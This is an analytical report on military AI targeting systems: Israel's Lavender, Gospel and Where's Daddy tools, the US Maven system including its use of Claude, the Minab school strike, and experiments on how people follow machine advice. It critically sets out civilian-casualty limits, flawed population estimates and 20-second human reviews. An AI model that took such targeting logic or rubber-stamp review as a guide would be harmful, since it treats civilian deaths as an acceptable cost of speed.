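About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use. Four of the officers said that at its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of them would have been marked wrongly.

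The figure of 3,700 is only illustrative. If the sample was 400, sampling error would be about three percentage points either way, for a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. A larger problem is that the list kept changing. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate was probably higher among the added names than in the sample, unless the staff drew the sample at the lowest threshold. The army may also have counted as correct some people whom others would call civilians, because "affiliated with Hamas" could include the ministry employees in the training data. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths.

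The accuracy figure also doesn't count anyone else in the house. A., another officer, gave the example of one operative at home with ten civilians. If a hundred such strikes with 90% accuracy killed everyone in the houses, only 90 of the 1,100 dead would be operatives, even if every marked man were home. The success rate under the accuracy check would still be 90%.

B. said that after the army approved the lists, he spent about 20 seconds on each person. The only required check on the identification was that the target was a man, often made by listening to his voice. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 37,000 hours if he researched each person for an hour.

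The check could not catch what B. considered the most common error, in which an operative had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The testimony points more to policy than to automation bias as the reason. Officers checked more thoroughly at first, then stopped because their instructions no longer required it and skipping the extra checks saved time.

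Some officers defended the arrangement, including two who described a tradeoff they knew about and accepted. One said that there was no time in a war to investigate every junior militant, so you accept the software's margin of error, including the risk of attacking the wrong person. The other, B., trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The army lost its best chance of learning the real error rate when it stopped checking the results. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to calls between relatives to find out whether the target had died and who had died with him. The officers said that the army stopped doing this for junior targets, again to save time. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a model without such feedback will repeat its errors and may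 get worse as conditions change. Colonel Yoav had described the method as including feedback from officers.

### Civilian casualty limits

The rating does not account for the people around a target. The army set a separate limit on civilian casualties. Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilians to be killed with each junior operative, whereas it had previously authorised none for people of that rank. They said the army applied this limit to every junior suspect without weighing his importance against the expected harm.

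The limit on civilian casualties changed over time, and it affected what the army did. B. said that in the first week staff attacked almost without considering civilian casualties. The limit then fell from 15 to 5, which made attacks difficult because staff could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. It later rose again.

The figures were much higher for senior commanders. Officers said the army knew it would kill more than 100 civilians in a strike on the commander of the Shuja'iya battalion, and that it authorised about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander. D., another source, said there was "a calculation", with one number for a brigade commander and another for a battalion commander. Each number was a ceiling, so it does not show exactly how many civilian deaths the army thought killing a commander was worth, though few armed forces have come so close to writing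 that down.

The limits on how many civilians a strike could put at risk are the best corroborated part of the testimony. The New York Times published its own investigation on 26 December 2024, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. The newspaper reported that immediately after the Hamas attack, the army let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. GDN Online reports that the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom helped select targets. According to The Forward, the army told the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement but had stayed within the law.

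According to Dawn, the newspaper also found that the army had removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day. The daily limit might have made someone look at the total, which a limit on each strike does not restrain. For example, a hundred strikes with 15 expected deaths each would all pass under a limit of 20, but together they would be expected to kill 1,500 people. Ben Daniel argues that this is how approving strikes individually can make mass killing look like thousands of separate lawful decisions.

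### Homes and cheap bombs

The officers said the army usually attacked junior suspects in their family homes because the suspects were easiest to find there. Surveillance records linked nearly everyone to a house. Software called Where's Daddy? tracked people's phones and alerted an officer when a marked person arrived home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details.

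Bombing operatives at home traded civilian lives for convenience, since catching the same man alone on a road would have taken more surveillance and patience. A. said that the army bombed operatives at home "without hesitation, as a first option", and that the system was built to look for them there. The officers knew this, but a tool that sends an alert when a man comes home and not when he leaves makes the alternative of striking him elsewhere harder to see.

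Sometimes a strike came hours after the alert that a target was home. One officer described a target whom staff located at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building when it was bombed.

Three officers said the army also saved money by using only unguided bombs against junior suspects, keeping more expensive ones for more important people. A suspect in a high-rise might be spared, because killing him there would require a costly bomb designed to hit a single floor. If he lived in a low building, the army could destroy the whole building and kill everyone inside. Under the principle of proportionality, a less valuable target justifies less harm to civilians, but here the army chose a weapon likely to kill more of them because the target's value was low.

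The army says most of the munitions it uses are precision-guided, and that aircraft systems make unguided ones accurate too. Abraham cites a December 2023 CNN report of a US intelligence estimate that about 45% of the air-to-ground munitions used in Gaza were unguided. Both claims can be true, and neither establishes which bombs the army used on junior suspects.

The army used a system called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, to produce a separate target list for buildings. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* explains that the army had set up a targeting directorate to build a bank of targets before any war, so that it would not run short. The Gospel sped up that work. Its lists reportedly included tunnels, militants' family homes and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacked in the hope that the shock would turn people against Hamas. Somebody has to adopt the policy of attacking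 buildings for that reason, whichever software finds them.

### The estimate of who was inside

To apply a civilian casualty limit, officers needed to know how many civilians were in a house. They said software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the proportion of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, the software counted ten residents as five. Intelligence staff used to verify who was inside, but the officers said the staff had largely stopped doing this to save time.

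An average like this is probably too low for the houses that the army bombed. Suppose that a neighbourhood has 100 houses with ten residents each, and that half the families leave together. The average is then five people per house, but 50 houses are empty and 50 contain ten people. If tracking software shows that a target has just come home to his family, his house is likely to be one of the full ones, with nine other people in it. Under a limit of five, the army could approve the strike based on the software's estimate, even though the true count would exceed the limit. Relatives who had moved in would widen the gap, and one officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

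Here the software's errors partly hid from officers how many people a strike might kill. An officer who compared an estimate of five with the limit had apparently followed the rule, even if twice as many people were about to die. But one source said the army knew the model could make such errors and used it anyway because it was faster, and B.'s complaint about the limit of five implies that officers could sometimes tell when a whole family was at home.

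Two other sources support parts of this account. Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the New York Times also found that the army used a "crude statistical model" of the risk to civilians. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch discovered data in the code of the army's evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, and seemed to be used to project civilian harm as well as track evacuation. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the army used it. By contrast, RUSI sees no reason to doubt the accuracy of the army's estimates, given how sophisticated Israeli intelligence is, but it does not address the problem of averaging over empty and crowded houses.

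### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account. On a web page last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says inclusion in the database can never be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and a separate operational commander decides whether to strike. Commanders must weigh military advantage against civilian harm for each strike, not by category.

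If officers followed these procedures, the 20-second check and the fixed limits could not have worked as the six men described. But the army's account mostly describes what its rules require, and it gives no figures for how long reviews took, how often analysts rejected a name or how accurate the database was. The army told the Washington Post, the NZ Herald's source, that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian casualties and made the process more accurate, but again gave no figures.

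In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify members of armed groups or to predict who belongs to one. This is hard to reconcile with the army's own earlier statements, because Colonel Yoav had described a tool for finding new suspects by ranking people and setting thresholds. He may have been describing a different system from Lavender, or the army may not regard a ranking as a prediction. RUSI observes that even a tool that only shows correlations would be a decision-support system, and that analysts would still need to know how reliable the correlations were.

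Human Rights Watch concluded that Lavender and three other tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that their use risks violating the laws of war. It acknowledged that it had no access to Lavender and could not document when and where the army used the tools or how far the army combined them with other intelligence. Some of its evidence came from press reports, including those based on the officers' accounts, so its findings only partly confirm those accounts.

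The officers disagreed on some points. E. said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only for the first week or two. Other sources said that Lavender's lists were approved about two weeks into the war, and one said that everyone it marked went into the tracking software some weeks after that. The officers may have worked in different places, since RUSI notes that targeting procedures probably varied between commanders. Much of the disagreement is about how long the practices lasted, which greatly affects how many deaths could be attributed to them.

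### Elliott and Cox on separate steps

Soon after the two accounts appeared, Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher and former infantry soldier, tried to reconcile them in *Expedient or Reckless?*. He proposed that the army was describing how the tools were supposed to work, while the officers were describing how people used them under pressure. He noted that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second review and had announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, which would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. He thought careful review was implausible at that pace, although some targets were probably known sites that staff had approved earlier.

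Brian Cox, a legal academic and former US military lawyer, objected in the comments below the article. He wrote that choosing a target and estimating the civilian harm are separate steps, and that the choice comes first. Lavender and the Gospel reportedly help with the choice, so he considered the harm estimate irrelevant to a discussion of them. He added that the formal estimate is a procedure for determining who has authority to approve a strike. In his view, an army can skip it in an urgent case and still consider civilians, and commanders can follow the law without a lawyer reviewing every file.

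Elliott agreed that the steps were separate for Lavender and the Gospel. He was concerned about a third tool, Fire Factory, which two Israeli academics had described as combining target development with the choice of weapons. He argued that using one tool for both removes a barrier between the people who identify targets and those who plan strikes. Cox replied that no such barrier exists and that the two groups protect civilians better by working closely together. They also disagreed about urgency. Elliott thought most of the early targets could have waited for full estimates, because Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October.

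Cox is right about the order of the steps, which matches US doctrine, but separating them does not make the ranking harmless. If Lavender's ranking does not factor in civilians, their protection depends entirely on the later step, which in the officers' account consisted of a fixed limit and an automatic estimate. The steps were also not independent in practice, because the decision to wait until a man was at home came between them and largely determined how many civilians there were to count.

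Cox also objected that Elliott had based an accusation of war crimes on hearsay from people whose reliability he could not judge. Elliott answered that he trusted the journalists' methods and that the army's own statements confirmed many of the facts. The objection is weaker for claims that have other support. The New York Times found the civilian casualty limits through its own interviews, and Colonel Yoav described ranking and thresholds in public. There is still little evidence besides the officers' word for the loose training label, the sample of several hundred and the 20-second review.

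### What soldiers and commanders knew

Yuval Abraham, who interviewed the six officers, has since made a film with Rachel Szor about the war, *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026). The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor spoke to 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. Some had calculated how many innocent people a strike on each house was likely to kill. One said that in hundreds of cases he had known in real time that a family was going about its normal life, with a television on or a baby crying, and had then cleared the strike.

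The film includes some testimony that Abraham had already published in his articles, so it is not fully independent of the earlier reporting. But it makes it less likely that the killing happened because software kept officers from knowing about the civilians. If Abraham and Szor are right to conclude that the killing was intentional, much of it did not result from an unstated tradeoff.

Other recent work adds more argument than evidence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of government AI systems, blames Lavender's loose definitions, its 10% error rate and the option for operators to defer to the system, but takes these facts from earlier reports. Ben Daniel believes that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and that AI let them carry it out on such a scale. By February 2026, Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, and Israeli military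 officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000. Neither total shows how many people died because of Lavender, since the army also struck targets it found in other ways.

According to the available testimony, most of the deadliest choices were orders or open practices. Officers knew that a target's military rank no longer mattered, that they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with a junior suspect, that they were bombing family homes with cheap bombs, and that about one name in ten was wrong. Training the ranking system on a better label would not have changed any of this. The software concealed narrower problems, chiefly whom its developers had counted as operatives and how far the estimates undercounted civilians in occupied houses. These problems could still be lethal, because officers gave a highly rated rescue worker the same 20-second check as a fighter.

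Senior leaders may have known less than the officers. A former senior military official complained that intelligence reports often left out whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI, according to Misbar's (2025) summary of a Washington Post investigation. A general who read that a man belonged to Hamas might then have had no reason to ask how "Hamas operative" was defined in the training data.

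## Public records of the US Maven system

The US armed forces have publicly shown far more of their main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, than Israel has shown of Lavender. Pentagon officials have demonstrated it on stage, and Palantir, the data-analysis company that builds it, has published its own demonstrations. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructs how the system works from these demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by Katrina Manson. Much is public about what the software can do, but very little about how it scores targets or strikes.

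### From sensors to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for people and vehicles, because it had more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it until 2018, then withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The software is now used for much more than video. More than 20,000 people reportedly used it in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that about 80,000 use it now, based on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems.

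Maven first gathers data. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models then put a yellow box around anything in the pictures that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. CSIS believes the system has improved dramatically since then, but gives no newer accuracy figures.

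Maven also includes a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and summarise documents. Users can ask it about files they upload, or build assistants that draw on military data. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action.

The ranker that CSIS describes is used after someone has picked a target. It produces a ranked list of aircraft or other forces that could carry out the strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen.

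### What time, distance and fuel leave out

In the public demonstrations, the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. A nearby aircraft will usually arrive sooner and burn less fuel, so sorting by any of these measures tends to put the nearest aircraft first. All three reflect the time and resources the attacker would use, and none depends on what the weapon would do to people near the target.

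Suppose that a drone six minutes away carries a bomb that planners expect to kill four civilians, while a jet eighteen minutes away carries a smaller bomb that they expect to kill one. The drone ranks first on time and distance, and probably on fuel. If the rules allow up to five civilian deaths, an officer who checks the top option will see that it passes and may never look at the jet. The force would then accept three more expected deaths to save twelve minutes, without anyone having decided that the trade was fair.

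Speed sometimes protects civilians. If a missile launcher is on an empty road and will reach a town in ten minutes, sending the nearest aircraft may well do the least harm. But the ranker would rank that aircraft first because it is near, and would do the same if the launcher were leaving the town.

Defenders can reply that staff estimate civilian harm in a separate step, and that a demonstration lasting a few minutes doesn't show everything the software considers. Some evidence supports this. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists estimates of collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) among the available targeting tools, alongside tools for prioritising courses of action and matching weapons to targets. CSIS writes that Maven displays information about civilian populations on the same screen as its other information. According to the Guardian, as cited in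 The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the software's advice on weapons also takes account of stockpiles and past performance against similar targets, which the list of time, distance and fuel omits. The Decoder article adds that the system uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

It is unclear from public accounts of Maven whether staff estimate harm for every option before they choose or only for the option at the top. If they estimate it for every option, the officer can see that the jet would kill fewer people and decide whether to wait. If they estimate it only for the top option, the officer can still reject the drone but will not learn from the estimate that the jet would kill fewer people.

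A separate step also needs people to do it. Before the war with Iran, the Pentagon dissolved its civilian protection mission as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority, ProPublica reports. Staff who worked on preventing civilian harm told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented particular deaths. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians in their AI tools, and so they don't get them.

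### Targets in order of importance

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The White House maintained that all were legitimate military targets, though news organisations reported damage to civilian buildings.

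In this war, Maven also ranked targets. The Washington Post reported that the system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare describes commanders asking for lists of a particular type of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and having the system rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

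Claude's contribution to the order is less clear. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls it an add-on that helps users operate the other parts of Maven, and says it did not directly recommend targets. The parts that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model. Defense One's account is compatible with the Washington Post's report if other software did the scoring and Claude passed on the results, but nobody outside the programme has shown that it worked this way.

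The criteria for importance are not public. Perhaps commanders told the system to rank air defences above factories, in which case the ranking applied a choice they had made openly, at least among themselves. Or the software may have inferred importance from intelligence reports and earlier target lists, in which case its users might not have known why one target outranked another. It is also not public whether a target lost points for being in a crowded district. Without the scores, or a target list that gives the expected deaths for each target, an investigator cannot work out what tradeoff the ranking implied between importance and expected deaths.

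The language model has since changed. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude and wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their military products. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with downloadable weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

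Sankar said that the users who build an application choose its model. If any of those applications helps order targets, two teams with the same data and the same instructions could get different lists because they picked different models. Replacing a model might also change the order without anyone deciding to change the priorities. The fact that operations continued smoothly doesn't show whether the order changed, because a list in a different order would be just as easy to work through.

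### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, a girls' school in Minab in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media first reported 165, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians in March. In July, *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state-run PressTV, reported 168. Klare gives more than 170, Defense One 175 and RUSI nearly 200. O'Connor's late-November figure is lower, at 156, including 120 children. International media had almost no access to the area in the first days, which made an independent count difficult.

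The building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and identified outdated targeting data as a possible cause. The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say he submitted a first report in April and that Central Command held on to it, KEYT reports. They demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November.

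A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, explains how the error may have lasted so long. An intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

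Accounts of AI's role differ. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), people familiar with the bombing campaign say that human analysts were responsible. They say the base was probably on a list that US staff had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find moving or unknown targets. Officials also told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare quotes these officials, but in describing Central Command's preliminary assessment he also writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He concludes that AI's role is unclear. RUSI also blames human error, but thinks AI tools were "almost certainly" involved in tracking or modelling the target, or in choosing the weapon. According to O'Connor, later press reports describe ignored warnings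 and over-reliance on AI.

All of this could be partly true. People may have left a false entry in the database, software may have put the site on a list for the first day, and officers may have trusted the list. The unreleased report might show whether anyone checked the school less carefully because it had appeared on a screen.

Even a ranking system with ideal weights could have put the school near the top. If the database lists a building as a naval facility and planners expect no civilians there, a penalty for each civilian death, however large, subtracts nothing from its score. The strike is therefore weak evidence that Maven undervalues civilians. It raises a separate question about how much checking commanders required. Vetting, the optional check on what a target is, might have caught the mistake, but it is not known whether anyone requested it. One former senior intelligence official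 told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Defense One argues that Maven finds targets faster than people can verify them, and cites Minab as a sign of this. That may be so, but slow procedures had already missed the school. The false entry had passed several reviews, and the analyst's note had been in an unconnected tool since 2019. The base was also a fixed site, which staff could have checked before the war began. Faster software can, however, bring many more old entries like this one to a commander in a single day.

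### Civilian harm in Somalia

One bad strike cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less likely. Namir Shabibi examined this question in an earlier campaign, the US air war against the insurgent group Al Shabaab in Somalia. He published the results in November 2026 as *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) with the Intercept.

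Maven reached a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Its developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The man who led its integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, and that there was no evidence it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

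The second finding is a fair answer to the claim that AI has already made air strikes safer, but the rise in harm is much harder to attribute to Maven. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes became more frequent. If 20 strikes kill 10 civilians in one year and 40 strikes kill 20 in the next, deaths double even though each strike is no more dangerous than before. Looser rules can also make each strike more dangerous by allowing attacks that commanders would previously have refused, and this would look the same as harm caused by the software.

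The number of US strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, so outside researchers cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. A test as strong as the Vietnam hamlet study would need something like two units that operated under the same rules but received the software at different times.

Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is better documented. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said the three were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

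As far as anyone has reported, the system correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The detection did not show whether the passengers were a threat, and the commander had to judge that during a raid. A model that finds more vehicles will leave commanders with more of these judgments to make, but a test of how many vehicles it finds would count each detection as a success.

### Speed and target counts as measures of success

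The public case for Maven rests mostly on its speed and how few people it needs. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that relied on more than 2,000. Sankar said planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours.

If those 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, each strike took four hours of work. One person who plans 1,000 strikes in four hours spends about 14 seconds on each. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that his staff had spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. But 3% of four hours is still about seven minutes, so even if software now does all the collecting, the time for analysis seems to have shrunk too. Both men were speaking loosely, and lawyers and commanders may review the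 strikes separately. The Pentagon still requires people to select all targets, but witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

A count of targets struck is easy to calculate but only loosely connected to winning, which is the weakness Hitch complained about in the 1950s. Destroying a school that a database lists as a naval building adds as much to the count as destroying a radar station. In July, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. By late November, Iran was still striking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz.

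Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The journalist Shashank Joshi, whom Defense One cites, similarly says that nothing in the process links the targets to the war's aims. Neither can show that a slower campaign would have achieved more, and destroying air defences quickly obviously helps the crews who fly afterwards. But once a list has run out, a headquarters that still judges itself by the number of targets has a reason to accept weaker ones, as the Israeli officers said they did on slow days. No public source shows whether Central Command did this.

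There is a serious case that faster analysis can protect civilians. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab, because software can compare old and new satellite images across a whole target list while searching public records. Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses. Some targeting experts want software to check every target against services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir now promotes its software partly as a way to protect civilians.

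Whether this happens depends on how armed forces use the time they save. If Maven lets a headquarters handle ten times as many targets, the headquarters could instead handle the same number and spend ten times as long on each. The first day in Iran suggests that US commanders used much of the saved time to strike more targets. Lewis thinks the greatest danger is a failure to check results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing procedures will repeat those errors faster.

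An automatic check would also add work. It would flag some real bases because they contain a clinic or stand next to a shop, and an analyst would have to look at each one. If the check flagged one in ten of a day's 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to resolve, it would add 50 hours of work. That is little for a headquarters that once needed 50 people for two weeks, but it is more than twelve times the four hours that Sankar says the whole plan now takes.

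## Experiments on people who use machine recommendations

The Pentagon and the Israeli army respond to concerns about targeting software by saying that people must approve each target. If a ranking undervalues civilians, those people can correct it only if they notice the problem or have some other reason to depart from the list. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people notice bad advice from a machine, including several with military cadets. In most of these experiments, the machine makes a factual error, such as labeling a friendly aircraft hostile.

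### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in the experiment behind *What is Human in Judgment?*. They had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds the cadet then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change the answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

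Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had already given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The West Point researchers compared their cadets with 702 of those adults, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
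| Changed answer after AI advice* | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after human advice* | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, extensively tested adviser* | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing* | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

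*These four rows use a lower count of changed answers, which the paper does not reconcile with the 14% and 23%.

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, the 95% confidence intervals were 4% to 12% for cadets and 15% to 21% for the public. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to either group. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for a less tested one, while the public responded almost equally to both.

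The public scored 52% in practice, little better than guessing between two possible answers. Wrong advice can mislead only people who would otherwise have answered correctly. If both groups were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, wrong advice changed about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

The paper suggests that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but cannot prove this. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, and they took the test three years after the public did. Neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets' error rate is also based on only 20 mistakes. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of easy rounds, but this figure seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

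In the larger study, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. A one-day introduction to AI might therefore make an army's staff rely on it more. But the study counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the people who relied most on the advice did not necessarily make the most mistakes. The West Point study measured mistakes directly and used a military sample. Both studies used the same task, so we can't tell from them whether the results hold for other kinds of judgement.

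### Uncertainty and feedback

People seem to rely on a machine most when they are unsure of themselves. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave 135 people a deliberately difficult memory task, presented as drone warfare. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and had to remember which symbol was on one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In 62% of these cases, their decision on whether to fire a missile went against their first judgement. Those who kept their answer had been more confident from the start.

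In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed people simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the objects in view, and asked whether they would shoot. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes. An analyst who has to judge from phone records whether a stranger is a fighter has much less evidence, and may be closer to the participants in the memory task run by Holbrook and colleagues, though they stress that it was not a model of real targeting.

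Whether people find out that advice was wrong also affects how much they rely on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38% of the time, but the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. The Israeli officers said their army had stopped checking who died in strikes on junior suspects, so reviewers would not have had this kind of feedback.

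### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes comes from real decisions. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced software to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The software predicted how likely each child was to be the subject of another call or to be removed from home, and displayed a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, it marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

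A technical fault then fed the software some wrong data, such as zeros in place of a family's past contacts with the authorities. The county disclosed the fault, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

Workers paid attention to the software but did not follow it blindly. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They investigated 66% of all the cases that appeared on screen as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the fault had wrongly put in that group. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families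 later opened a case for more than half of the underrated group that workers had sent for investigation, compared with 15% of the others, so the call workers had apparently recognised real need.

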